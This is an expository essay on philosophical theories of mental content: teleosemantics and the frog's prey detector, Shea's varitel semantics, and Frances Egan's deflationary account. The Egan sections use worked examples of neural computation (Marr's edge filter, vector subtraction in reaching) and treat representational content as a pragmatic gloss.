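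Evolutionary history alone cannot settle whether Millikan or Neander is right, because natural selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. Neander's example is an antelope whose altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets it graze on higher ground and so improves its diet and its chances of surviving. Likewise, the frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog to catch them and so fed it. Neander fixes the content by an early link in this chain, and Millikan by a later one. Nicholas Agar proposed "small dark moving frog food", and Manolo Martínez argued that the content is the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together, which is something like "fly". Each theory gives a fairly determinate answer to the description problem, but the answers conflict.

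Some teleosemanticists accept the indeterminacy. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's content is mildly indeterminate, more like vagueness than a complete breakdown of meaning, and that there are good reasons to think the indeterminacy does not extend to human beliefs.

Standard teleological theories face a problem because they make content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", a physical duplicate of himself that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, but on these theories it would have no beliefs, because its parts have no history of selection. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition that Swampman has beliefs is simply false, just as it would have been false in 1700 to think that there could be water without H₂O, even though nobody could have known this. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*,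 Egan raises a different objection: a mechanism's evolutionary history may not matter to a scientist who wants to explain how it works now.

### Adding resemblance

A map represents a town partly because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places in the town. Robert Cummins, William Ramsey and Oron Shagrir have proposed versions of the idea that mental representation also works by structural similarity between a set of internal states and what they represent. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie call the relation a "second-order resemblance", since the relations among the states have to match the relations among the things they represent, but the states need not look like those things.

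In the toad's case, resemblance works best for the "at location x" part of the content. Suppose that neighbouring cells in the toad's brain respond to neighbouring places in front of it. The arrangement of the cells would then resemble the arrangement of the places. But it would also resemble the arrangement of points on the retina, because light from neighbouring places falls on neighbouring points. Resemblance alone therefore does not determine whether the cells represent places or points on the retina, or whether the thing at location x is represented as a fly, food or something small and dark.

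The difficulty is general because isomorphisms are easy to find, as Egan notes in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*. If cell A tends to be active together with cell B, and B with C, but A not with C, this structure matches three places along a path, but also three stops on a bus route and three consecutive days of the week. Resemblance, like covariation, is also symmetrical, whereas representation is not. Egan concludes that a theory of this kind has to add something, such as how the system uses the structure. She leaves open whether any addition could narrow the content to one candidate without breaking the naturalistic constraint.

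### Combining the ingredients

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea combines functions, correlations and resemblance in a theory he calls varitel semantics. On this theory, content depends on a system's task functions and on the relations to the world that the system uses to perform them.

A task function is an outcome that is robust and stabilised, or that someone designed the system to produce robustly. An outcome is robust if the system produces it across a range of inputs and external conditions. It is stabilised if producing it contributed to evolutionary success, was reinforced by learning, or helped the individual organism survive. Because learning and survival count as well as evolution, a Swampman could begin to have contents soon after it started interacting with its surroundings.

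The relation that the system exploits can be a correlation or a structural correspondence. Rats have place cells, which fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for nearby places tend to be active together. A rat uses this correspondence to work out routes, so two cells being active together represents that their places are close. Shea counts a resemblance as a structural representation only if the system's processing uses it, which rules out most easily found resemblances.

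Correlations are also easy to find, since Shea requires only that the state make a condition more probable than it would otherwise be. He narrows them down to those that explain, without help from any further correlation, how the system performs its task functions. The frog's firing correlates with little black things, but this helps explain how frogs got fed only if we add that little black things in the pond tend to be nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so Shea takes "nutritious flying object" to be the content.

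The table compares the results for the frog, leaving aside any further conditions that critics have suggested.

| Theory | Content of the firing | Near or far cause | Fly, food or small dark moving thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning period | "Fly", if only flies appeared in training | Not settled | Not settled |
| Asymmetric dependence | Probably a retinal pattern | Settled, but in favour of the near cause | Not reached |
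| Millikan | "Frog food" | Settled | Settled |
| Neander | "Small dark moving thing" | Settled, though critics dispute how | Settled |
| Resemblance alone | None in particular | Not settled | Not settled |
| Shea | "Nutritious flying object" | Settled | Mostly settled |

None of these theories solves Quine's problem. Egan points out that a detector of undetached fly parts would get nutrients into the frog's stomach just as well as a detector of flies. The other relations in the table don't distinguish the two either, because anything that correlates with a fly, or is caused by one, also correlates with or is caused by its undetached parts. *From indeterminacy to normativity* (2025), which connects Quine's scepticism with teleosemantics, treats as an open question how content could be specific enough to support communication and scientific theorising.

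### Egan's objection to Shea

In *Content is pragmatic*, a review of Shea's book, Egan (2020) does not deny that the relations in these theories exist, but argues that there are too many of them. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the frog's cell to fire, and the firing objectively depends on each. The three occur together in the frog's normal environment, so the frog exploits all three correlations equally. Egan grants that mentioning nutritious objects gives a clearer and simpler explanation of how frogs get nutrients. But she argues that theorists, not frogs, prefer clear and simple explanations, so a naturalistic theory cannot use that preference to fix content.

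Shea replied in *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies* (2019) that his test depends on which conditions caused the behaviour to become stable, not on clarity. Frogs survived because their tongues landed on something nutritious, and its being black did not help to feed them. Similarly, heavier objects are often larger, but it is their mass that tips the scales, not their volume. Shea also compared content to the length of a text. Longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but the number of words fixes the length. In the same way, the explanation that names the real cause may be clearer, but its clarity does not fix the content.

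Shea gives a fuller example with a rat that sets off from one place in a maze and finds food. A place cell that fires at the start correlates with the rat's location, with a black dot on the floor there, and with the angles between the landmarks the rat can see. Only the location explains why setting off in that direction led to food, so only the location is a candidate for the content. He concedes that some indeterminacy remains, because it may be unclear whether the biological category "fly" or the ecological category "nutritious flying object" causes the frog's survival. But he argues that none of this is up to the person giving the explanation. He adds that even if causal relations in biology did depend on observers, content would be no more interest-relative than the properties other sciences describe.

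The reply works against the claim that Shea prefers one content because it makes the explanation more transparent. Egan's three generalisations concern what makes the cell fire, whereas Shea's test concerns what made the strike worth repeating. But the reply leaves open which of these questions determines content. Neander asks what the visual system responds to and arrives at "small dark moving thing", an answer that also rests on causal facts. Shea himself allows that when an early signal serves several purposes, as such signals usually do, its content is more likely to be something like "little black thing". Nothing about the frog seems to make content depend on the history of its success rather than the sensitivity of its eye.

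This is close to Egan's broader charge that theorists' explanatory interests determine which of the many natural relations counts as fixing content. Shea can reply that his relations belong to a cluster of properties that occur together in nature, and that this cluster explains why there are so many representing systems and why it is useful to describe them that way. Scientists defend other classifications on similar grounds, so if these grounds make a classification depend on people's interests, much of science depends on those interests too. Shea made the same point about causal explanation in biology.

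### The motive for a deflationary account

No theory has won general agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none is commonly thought to separate the causes that fix content from other causes without relying on notions that are already semantic. Teleosemanticists often say something similar about their own field. Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* proposes a new solution because, in his view, the existing ones fail. Philosophers were still proposing new accounts of what the frog represents in the 2020s, such as the "causal-behavioral teleosemantics" in Withrington's *Frogs recognize prey* (2024). Adding further conditions may not help. Egan warns that if the relation becomes too elaborate, nobody will be able to see why that particular relation should determine content.

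Scientists still assign contents such as edges and places to cells in the brain. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, distinguishes circuits that represent from circuits that merely respond. On its account, the muscle stretch reflex is a mere response, but the visual system that forms images needs internal representations. Egan doubts that scientists who talk this way have found the relation philosophers have been looking for. Shea suggested in 2013 that scientists take contents for granted and leave philosophers to explain what gives a state its content. Egan partly agrees, but notes that this would disappoint the many philosophers who hoped cognitive science would explain content for them. She therefore looks for an account that fits how scientists assign contents.

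This gap between philosophical theory and scientific practice motivates a deflationary account but does not prove that one is correct. Egan says it would be premature to dismiss tracking theories. The lack of agreement about the frog may show only that the frog is a poor test case, which would be so if Bergman is right that the frog's mental content is indeterminate while the contents of human beliefs are not. It is also not obvious that deflationism is a separate option. Neander (2015) argued in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist* that the view is unstable and, when pressed, threatens to collapse into naturalism, dualism, or the eliminativist view that there are no mental contents.

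## What it is for a mechanism to compute a mathematical function

Egan's account begins with the claim that part of the brain computes a mathematical function. A mathematical function pairs arguments with values. Addition, for example, pairs the arguments 2 and 3 with the value 5. Scientists propose that circuits in the brain add, subtract and average, and Egan takes these proposals literally. On her view, a brain computes in the same sense as a pocket calculator. But numbers are not physical states, so it is not obvious how either a brain or a calculator can add them.

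### Two mappings and an adder

Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, explained how an adding machine computes addition. Button presses and displays are physical states of the machine, and its wiring links each sequence of presses to a display. The machine adds because we can interpret the presses and displays as numbers in such a way that the display always stands for the sum of the numbers entered.

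Egan builds on this picture and separates two mappings:

- The realization function, f_R, groups the system's physical states into vehicles. It puts states together when they play the same role in the process, and ignores their other differences.
- The interpretation function, f_I, pairs those vehicles with the arguments and values of a mathematical function.

A system computes addition if there are mappings of this kind under which its causal transitions keep step with sums. Whenever the system goes into the states that realize vehicles s1 and s2, this must cause it to go into a state that realizes a vehicle s3, where

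f_I(s3) = f_I(s1) + f_I(s2)

Suppose a device has two input wires and one output wire, and any voltage within 0.05 volts of a voltage in the table counts as the same vehicle.

| Physical state | Vehicle, given by f_R | Number, given by f_I |
|---|---|---|
| First input wire at about 0.4 volts | A | 2 |
| Second input wire at about 0.6 volts | B | 3 |
| Output wire at about 1.0 volts | C | 5 |

Someone sets the input wires to 0.41 and 0.58 volts, and the circuit drives the output wire to 0.99 volts. The realization function classifies these voltages as A, B and C, and the interpretation function pairs A, B and C with 2, 3 and 5. Since 2 + 3 = 5, the device has done what an adder should do.

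A device computes addition only if it goes into the state for the correct sum for every pair of inputs it can take. Going into the state for 5 when given 2 and 3 is not enough, because a device that ignored its second input, squared the first and added 1 would do the same. Given 4 and 3, however, that device would go into the state for 17 rather than 7.

The labels on a machine do not settle what its states stand for in the computation. Cummins imagines an adding machine with mislabelled buttons and crossed display wires. A displayed "5" would still mean five to us, but to find out what it stands for in the machine, we would have to find the interpretation on which the machine's transitions are sums. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir doubts that a device's causal organization always singles out one such interpretation, while Egan holds that the causal facts are enough.

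Egan is most firmly a realist about the vehicles. She compares them to genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore some of their other chemical properties. Similarly, the realization function groups neural states by their role in a cognitive process. Scientists choose which differences to ignore, but they do not create the causal powers of the states they group.

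A vehicle can be the state of a whole network instead of a separate symbol like a digit on a display. Egan's *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* discusses the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's model of how people keep their eyes still. People can hold their gaze at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must keep some record of where the eyes are pointing. Seung proposed that a network in the brainstem does this by adding up signals about eye movements. If the eyes start 5 degrees to the right of centre, then move 10 degrees further right and 4 degrees back, the running total is 11 degrees to the right. Only the state of the whole network, not any single cell, stands for 11 degrees, so here the realization function has to group states of the whole network.

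### An edge filter

Egan's main example is David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision. An early stage of the visual system receives light intensities from points across the retina and has to find where intensity changes sharply. According to Marr, it does this by computing the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian replaces the intensity at each point with a weighted average of the intensities around it, which reduces the effect of stray fluctuations. The Laplacian measures how quickly the rate of change in intensity is itself changing. This quantity changes sign at a sharp boundary, and Marr called the place where it does so a zero-crossing.

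In a simple example, a row has six points, with three dark points on the left and three bright points on the right. Smoothing replaces each point's value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour's value, half of its own and a quarter of its right neighbour's, but leaves the end values unchanged. The second difference at a point is the sum of its two neighbours' smoothed values minus twice its own smoothed value.

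| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed intensity | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | |

At position 3, for example, the smoothed value is 10/4 + 10/2 + 50/4 = 20, and the second difference is 10 + 40 − 2 × 20 = 10. The second difference changes sign between positions 3 and 4, where the dark part of the row meets the bright part.

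In this example, the realization function would group states of the light-sensitive cells into input vehicles and states of later cells into output vehicles. The interpretation function would pair the input vehicles with the numbers in the row for light intensity, and the output vehicles with the second differences. If the causal connections between the cells take every row of inputs to the correct row of outputs, the circuit computes this function.

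Michael Kirchhoff denies that any brain literally does what Marr described. In his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that the formula for the Laplacian of a Gaussian assumes a continuous, noise-free pattern of light and unlimited precision, and requires a sum over an infinite domain, which no neuron can perform. Egan agrees in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that the model idealizes, but thinks it can still be approximately true of the brain. She adds that every physical system is noisy, so Kirchhoff's argument would also show that laptops do not compute.

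The filter in the six-point example uses three weights and no infinite sum, and a circuit could apply it as it stands. So Kirchhoff's point about infinity shows at most that the brain computes a finite approximation of Marr's function. The realization function also allows for some noise, just as 0.41 volts still counted as vehicle A in the adder. But if the noise were so large that the same light regularly produced different vehicles, the claim that the circuit computes this function would be false. *Explaining representation* (Egan 2013) similarly holds that a model is wrong if no neural structure can compute the proposed function even under idealization.

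### A reaching arm

Egan takes her other main example from a 2005 book by the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise on how the brain controls movement. A person sits at a table and reaches for an object. The hand could take infinitely many routes to the object, but it usually moves smoothly along a straight line. Shadmehr and Wise break the task down into three computations, which Egan sets out as follows:

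1. The brain computes where the hand is in eye-centred coordinates, using the angles of the joints and signals from the muscles of the arm, neck and eyes. This is called forward kinematics. The brain also computes the position of the target, from the image on the retina and the orientation of the eyes and head.
2. It subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. The result is the difference vector, which gives the distance and direction that the hand has to move.
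3. It converts the difference vector into the changes of joint angle that will move the hand that way. This is called inverse kinematics.

Suppose positions are measured in centimetres, rightwards and upwards from a fixed point. The target is at (30, 20) and the hand is at (10, 5).

(30, 20) − (10, 5) = (20, 15)

The hand has to move 20 centimetres to the right and 15 centimetres up, a straight-line distance of 25 centimetres. The brain repeats the computation as the hand moves. When the hand reaches (18, 11), the difference vector is (12, 9), and when the hand reaches the target, the vector is (0, 0).

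Shadmehr and Wise place the three computations in the posterior parietal, premotor and primary motor cortex, respectively. They describe the computations as analog processes in networks of neurons, so the vehicles are not digits here either. For the subtraction, the interpretation function pairs some states of the network with the vectors (30, 20) and (10, 5), and another state with their difference, (20, 15).

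### A description that fits anywhere

Egan calls a description like "this mechanism subtracts vectors" a function-theoretic characterization. Such a characterization specifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, regardless of the mechanism's surroundings or what the organism uses it for.

Her example is a mariner looking for buried treasure who knows the distance and bearing from the home port to both the ship and the treasure. If the treasure is 30 miles east and 20 miles north of the port, and the ship is 10 miles east and 5 miles north of it, the ship has to travel 20 miles east and 15 miles north. The mariner finds this course by the same subtraction that the reaching arm uses, although the two have almost nothing physical in common. The psychologist Randy Gallistel gave a similar explanation of how the Tunisian desert ant finds its way home, in which the ant computes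 the displacement from its current position to its nest.

Marr's filter is just as general. The numbers 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 could be the loudness of a sound at six successive moments. The filter's output would still be 10, 10, −10, −10, and the sign change would mark when the sound suddenly grew louder. Egan thinks it plausible that each sense has such a mechanism.

Orlandi doubts that such mechanisms would be of the same kind, and considers it an open question whether states of the auditory system that compute this function are the same kind of state as those in the visual system. In Orlandi's view, the answer depends on what the states represent, and are designed to represent, in the system they belong to. Orlandi compares them to a barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures. The comparison shows that a device can be classified by its use.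 But the barometer works in the same way in both uses, and Egan's classification is meant to capture how a mechanism works. Engineers use both kinds of classification, so the example does not show that hers is wrong.

According to Egan, a function-theoretic characterization has two explanatory advantages. First, mathematicians usually understood the function long before anyone applied it to the brain. Once we know that a circuit subtracts vectors, we can understand a confusing collection of inputs and outputs as instances of a single operation. Second, the description covers inputs that nobody has tested. A scientist who has observed only ten reaches can work out the difference vector for an eleventh.

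These predictions hold in abnormal surroundings too. Suppose a shadow falls across a smooth floor in low light and produces the intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. The filter's output is again 10, 10, −10, −10, because its computation doesn't depend on what caused the difference in light. A person may mistake the shadow for the edge of a step. The filter would also compute the same function in a brain kept alive in a vat, or on a planet where light behaved so differently that the result was no help in seeing.

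The same goes for reaching. Suppose a coin lies at (30, 15) in a basin of water, but the water bends the light so that the coin appears to be at (30, 20). The brain correctly subtracts the hand's position, (10, 5), from (30, 20), but the hand ends up 5 centimetres too high. Egan also describes cases in which the computation itself goes wrong. A person who has drunk too much may overshoot a cup because the motor system miscalculated the difference vector. If it produced (24, 18) instead of (20, 15), the hand would travel 30 centimetres instead of 25. An observer who only measured where the hand stopped would see a missed target in both cases. We need the function-theoretic characterization to tell whether the failure comes from the surroundings or the mechanism.

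Some philosophers of science, known as the new mechanists, think that a description this abstract does not explain anything by itself. David M. Kaplan requires that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to identifiable parts or activities of the underlying mechanism, and that the mathematical relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Egan replies that Seung's model of eye position would fail this test, because the value it computes corresponds to a state of the whole network rather than to one of its parts. She also points out that people often accept explanations that leave out physical detail. For example, arson can explain a forest fire even if nobody has described the chemistry of the burning wood.

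Egan still says that a computational model is incomplete until scientists have specified how the brain carries out the computation. She therefore disagrees with the mechanists about whether an incomplete model can already explain something, and about how closely its variables must match the brain's parts once the details are known.

### Why subtracting amounts to reaching here

Subtracting vectors is not the same as reaching, since the mariner does it without moving an arm. The function-theoretic characterization therefore does not explain why computing this function helps an organism see or grasp things. Egan answers that a mechanism accomplishes a cognitive task by computing a mathematical function in a certain environment, and that the theory has to include the facts about the environment that make this work. She calls these facts the ecological component.

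The environment matters to the edge filter because light on Earth behaves in regular ways. A single sharp change of intensity might be an accident of the image, so Marr's theory compares the results of several filters that smooth the image by different amounts. Smoothing the row of six points a second time gives 10, 12.5, 22.5, 37.5, 47.5, 50. The second differences are 7.5, 5, −5 and −7.5, and the sign still changes between positions 3 and 4. In our environment, sharp changes that appear at the same place on several scales usually correspond to a physical change in the scene, such as in depth, the orientation of a surface, the lighting or how much light a surface reflects. Because of this regularity, an organism that computes the function can use it to find the boundaries of objects.

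Shimon Ullman's account of motion perception depends even more clearly on a fact about the environment. Ullman proposed that the visual system recovers the three-dimensional shape of a moving object from three different views of four points that do not lie in one plane. It computes the only rigid arrangement of the points that is consistent with all three views. This gives the right answer only because most objects keep their shape as they move. If objects usually changed shape as they moved, the mechanism would compute the same function but get their shapes wrong.

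The relevant facts about reaching include two correlations. The brain state that serves as the first term in the subtraction normally varies with the target's position, and the state that serves as the second normally varies with the hand's. Given these correlations, a movement that brings the difference to zero also brings the hand to the target. Water disrupts the first correlation, so the person reaching for the coin missed.

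In Egan's account, covariation therefore helps to explain why the mechanism succeeds, but it need not give the state a meaning, as tracking theories claim it does. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan insists that the causal relation between a vehicle and the stimulus it responds to is an essential part of the theory.

Mohan Matthen, a philosopher of perception, objected that no description of human motor control could be neutral about the environment, because the system depends on the joints, eyes and thumbs that humans happen to have. Egan agrees that the theory must include such facts, and that scientists have to study the environment to find out what a system is computing, but she denies that these facts belong in the description of the mechanism itself. The objection has little force against the subtraction, which does not depend on anatomy. It has more force against the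 function that converts joint angles into hand position, which depends on the lengths of the upper arm and forearm. But a robot arm with the same proportions could compute the same function in a factory, so even this description does not tie the mechanism to a human body.

### The theory proper

Egan calls the full scientific account of a capacity the "theory proper". She lists five parts: the function computed, the algorithms used to compute it, the structures the algorithms operate on, the processes that act on those structures, and the ecological component. A complete theory also describes how neurons realize all this. The table applies the list to her two main examples.

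| Part of the theory proper | Edge filter | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Function computed | Laplacian of a Gaussian | Forward kinematics, vector subtraction and inverse kinematics |
| Algorithm | Smooth the values, then take second differences | Locate hand and target, subtract, convert to joint angles, and repeat |
| Structures | Arrays of input and output vehicles | Patterns of activity that realize the vectors and angles |
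| Processes | Causal steps from the input array to the output array | Causal steps from each pattern of activity to the next |
| Ecological component | Sharp changes that coincide on several scales usually occur at physical boundaries | Internal states normally vary with the positions of hand and target |
| Neural realization | Largely unspecified | Networks in three areas of the cortex |

The function and the algorithm are separate entries because different algorithms can compute the same function. Instead of smoothing the row first, a circuit could add a quarter of the value two places to the left to a quarter of the value two places to the right, then subtract half of the value at the point itself. At position 3 this gives 10/4 + 50/4 − 10/2 = 10, as before, and the two methods also agree at the other positions if the end values continue beyond the row. Two circuits that worked in these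 two ways would have the same function-theoretic characterization, but the theories of how they worked would differ.

Every component except the ecological one describes the mechanism in a way that holds in any environment, so we can use these components to predict what it will do even where it does not help the organism. The ecological component describes a particular environment and explains why the mechanism succeeds there. Egan holds that together the components are enough to explain the organism's success at seeing or grasping, and its occasional failures. None of them includes a claim that a state represents an edge, a cup or a fly. Egan calls this kind of content "cognitive content" and does not count it as part of the theory proper.

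### Mathematical content

The theory proper contains one kind of content, which Egan calls mathematical content. When a mechanism computes a function, its input states represent the function's arguments and its output states represent the function's values. In the adder, vehicle A has the mathematical content 2, and in the reaching example one pattern of activity has the content (20, 15). If a mechanism overheats or is exposed to a harmful substance, it may go into the state for a vector other than the correct difference, and Egan counts this as misrepresenting the result.

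In 2014 Egan described mathematical content as essential in computational theories, and she later explained why. To describe a device as computing a function is just to interpret its inputs and outputs as the function's arguments and values. A device that computed a different function would be a different computational mechanism, so the same mechanism could not have had different mathematical contents. Moving a visual filter from the eye to the ear would not change its mathematical contents.

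Mathematical content comes from the mapping, not from the natural relations that tracking theories rely on. As Cummins puts it, there is an important sense in which an adding machine "represents numbers because it adds". Numbers and vectors do not cause anything, so the number 2 could never have made a cell fire, and Egan thinks an appeal to evolutionary function also fails.

Egan has since put less weight on the word "represents". In slides from 2018 she recommended being "straightforwardly realist" about mathematical contents. In her reply to Kirchhoff, she calls the representational description a trivial consequence of saying that a system computes a particular function. In the precis of her 2025 book, she sees little point in asking whether the brain's states "really represent specific vectors", and she gives a pragmatic rationale for attributing mathematical content, as she had always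 done for cognitive content. She has held throughout that describing a mechanism as computing a function picks out a real causal organization. This leaves open whether mathematical contents are determinate, which Facchin (2024) disputes in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, and whether they should be called contents at all, as Orlandi wonders.

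## How content is assigned as a gloss on the theory

Vision scientists routinely say that certain brain states represent edges. Egan treats such claims as an intentional gloss on the theory proper. An intentional gloss is an informal characterization of internal states as representing things in the world. It assigns the cognitive contents that the theory proper leaves out.

### The three claims of Egan's book

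Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) rests on three claims. The first is that calling a state of the mind or brain a representation does not require assuming that a privileged relation connects it to what it represents. When someone thinks about Paris, their brain state may have many connections with the city, through visits, photographs and conversations. In an exchange under the Brains Blog's *Symposium* on the book, Egan allows that some of these connections are causal, and that some give people a reason to interpret the state as being about Paris. But she denies that the interpretation is itself a special relation between the person's brain and the city.

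The second claim is that content is not an essential property of a mental state, because the same kind of state might have had a different content or none. If Marr's filter were part of the ear, scientists would take its states to represent changes in sound. If an organism's normal surroundings were so strange that the filter did not help it see, scientists might not assign the filter's states any cognitive content.

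The third claim is that people always attribute content for pragmatic reasons, as a way of describing features of the mind that are not themselves intentional. Egan applies this to everyday life as well as to science. We say that a neighbour believes it is raining because this helps us predict that the neighbour will take an umbrella, and we describe an experience as being of something red because this lets us assess whether the experience is accurate. Egan thinks the facts about a state rule out most of the contents that someone might attribute to it, so these attributions are not arbitrary.

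### How a theorist chooses a content

The capacity that a theorist wants to explain limits the contents the theorist can assign. Vision scientists want to explain how an organism sees what is around it, so they look for properties that affect the light reaching the eye. They say that early visual states represent light intensities and changes in intensity, and that later ones represent changes in depth and surface orientation. Scientists who study reaching assign contents such as the positions of objects and changes in joint angles.

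The state also has to track what it supposedly represents. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan imagines someone interpreting a system's states as representing Dow Jones share prices. This interpretation is justified only if the states rise and fall with the market, which is extremely unlikely unless the market has some causal effect on them. Egan accepts this part of tracking theories.

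The system must also use the tracking state in a way that contributes to the capacity being explained. Suppose a cell fires whenever a horizontal edge comes into view, but no process that helps the animal see uses its firing. Egan would not think that the correlation alone justified saying that the cell represents edges.

Several contents usually still fit the facts, and the theorist chooses among them according to what they want to explain. For the frog, a theorist explaining the animal's role in its environment may choose "fly", one explaining how it survives may choose "food", and one explaining how its prey-catching mechanism works may choose "small dark moving thing". Egan adds that "fly" draws attention to what normally causes the cell to fire, while "frog food" draws attention to what the firing leads to.

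Explanatory interests also settle the other two kinds of indeterminacy. Theorists usually say that a state represents a cat rather than a catlike pattern on the retina because they want to explain how the organism deals with its surroundings. They choose "fly" over "undetached fly part" because they write in a public language in which flies are the ordinary objects. A tracking theorist could not appeal to either reason without violating the naturalistic constraint.

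Theorists may also choose a content because it is easy to work with. Marr's theory includes a structure, EDGE, that can represent a change in depth, surface orientation, lighting or reflectance. Egan writes its name in capitals to distinguish the vehicle from its content. If a structure has too many causes, a theorist may prefer a content closer to the eye and say, for example, that zero-crossings represent sharp changes in the image. This helps readers follow what the system is doing at that stage.

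One reader asked Egan how theorists can know which correlations matter without first interpreting the internal states. She replied that a theorist starts from a capacity, looks for features of the environment that correlate with its successful exercise, and tests hypotheses about which of them the internal states track. None of this requires interpreting the states. But she also said that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic, and the reader objected that, if so, pragmatic choices affect the theory proper too. Even the description "prey-catching mechanism" reflects an interest, since a chemist could describe the same processes without mentioning prey. The philosopher Pierre Jacob raised a similar worry when he introduced Egan's 2021 lectures in Paris (Institut Jean Nicod, *Conférences et Prix Jean-Nicod 2021*), asking whether she is entitled to count the ecological component as part of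 the theory proper rather than the gloss.

Egan replied that scientists describe the capacity in intentional terms, but their explanation of it need not be intentional. A scientist's interests determine whether anyone measures how often the frog's cell fires at flies, but not the result. On Egan's view, whether the firing represents a fly does depend on those interests, even after all the measurements are in. The theory proper can therefore be selective about what it measures and still differ from the gloss.

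### What the gloss is for

The main job of a gloss is to connect the theory to the capacity it is supposed to explain. Scientists start with a capacity described in intentional terms, such as knowing where a cup is or seeing the three-dimensional layout of a room. The resulting theory describes arrays of values, vector subtractions and patterns of firing. Someone could follow all the mathematics and still wonder what it has to do with seeing. Saying that a certain structure represents an edge makes the connection clear. Egan calls such talk "connective tissue".

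Egan thinks we would probably need a gloss even if tracking theorists found a natural condition that fixed content. The condition would probably be so complicated, or include so many alternatives, that we would still have to explain how it relates to meaning as we ordinarily understand it.

A gloss also helps people keep track of what happens inside the system. In the reaching example, the process is much easier to follow if we say that one pattern of activity represents the hand's position, another the target's position, and a third the distance and direction between them. This description may be highly idealized.

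Scientists sometimes attribute content before there is any theory to gloss. A vision scientist may propose that some cells represent edges, look for the cells, work out exactly what makes them fire, and then revise the original description. Egan calls the early attribution a placeholder. Mace and Roskies see such attributions as evidence against her, because researchers identify vehicles by provisionally assigning them contents and then adjusting both. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan accepts this description of how research proceeds but denies that it makes content part of the finished theory. She also rejects their suggestion that she introduced the gloss only to avoid the problem of naturalizing content, and argues that scientists in general use glosses to explain and develop their theories.

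Finally, a gloss lets us sort the occasions on which a mechanism operates into accurate ones and mistaken ones.

### Mistakes relative to a task

When someone in poor light mistakes a shadow on the floor for the edge of a step, Marr's filter still computes its function correctly, which leaves open what the mistake consists in.

On Egan's account, the mistake depends on what the theorist set out to explain. The theorist wanted to know how people see what is around them, and so interpreted the filter's output as representing an edge. Here there is only a shadow, so the mechanism has misrepresented it as an edge. Egan explains the Ames room in the same way. Its builders distort its shape so that it looks like an ordinary room from one viewpoint. The visual system computes what it always does, but in this room the computation doesn't give an accurate view of the space.

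If the theorist had instead wanted to know how the eye registers changes in light, the content might have been "sharp change in intensity", and the output would have been accurate. The table applies the same reasoning to the frog's cell. Each column shows one content that a theorist might assign.

| What makes the cell fire | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
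| An edible beetle | Mistaken | Accurate | Accurate |
| A moving pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Accurate |
| An electrode, with nothing in view | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Egan has described misrepresentation in two ways. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she writes that we attribute misrepresentation to a device when it performs its usual mathematical task but fails at the cognitive one. In the precis of her 2025 book, a run of the process is mistaken if something other than the normal stimulus conditions caused it. The second description seems safer. If a frog's cell fires at a real fly but the frog misses because its tongue is injured, the cell has not misrepresented anything.

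When content is assigned as a gloss, whether a state has misrepresented something depends on which content was chosen for it. Philosophers usually think that a state with genuine intentionality, by contrast, can be wrong whether or not anyone has interpreted it.

### Visua and Twin Visua

Egan illustrates how convenience affects the choice of content with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Gabriel Segal. Visua, a visual mechanism, computes the depth of nearby objects from small differences in the positions of points in the retinal images. On Earth, its states covary with the edges of objects, and the theorist who studies it describes it as representing edges.

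Twin Visua is a physical duplicate of Visua on another planet, Twin Earth. It computes the same functions with the same algorithms and the same kind of neural hardware. But light behaves differently on Twin Earth, so Twin Visua's states covary with shadows instead of edges. Tracking shadows happens to help the creatures there see what is around them, so Twin Visua is a visual mechanism too.

The theorist on Earth has written a popular textbook, and the publisher's editor asks for an edition that would sell on both planets. The computational theory needs no changes, but the gloss does, because "edge" would be wrong on Twin Earth and "shadow" would be wrong on Earth. The theorist therefore invents the term "edgedow" for a property that covers both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix to learn how edgedows relate to seeing the objects around them. The editor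 gives up on a single gloss and publishes the same theory with a separate one for each planet.

"Edgedow" is not a narrow content, one that all physical duplicates share whatever their surroundings, because another duplicate on a third planet might track something that is neither an edge nor a shadow. Covering that planet would require a still more general term, and so on. Egan concludes that a textbook for every possible environment would probably not assign anything that looked like ordinary content.

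If Visua and Twin Visua are the same mechanism, the theory of what they compute applies on both planets, but the gloss "represents edges" doesn't. This helps explain why Egan keeps content out of the theory proper. She thinks scientists want theories that still hold in environments where a particular gloss doesn't.

However, the story is consistent with there being a fact about what Visua represents. A tracking theorist could accept every detail and say that Visua's states represent edges and Twin Visua's represent shadows, because those are what the two mechanisms track. The two planets differ in exactly the respects that tracking theorists think determine content. The poor sales show only that Earth's readers found "edge" more convenient.

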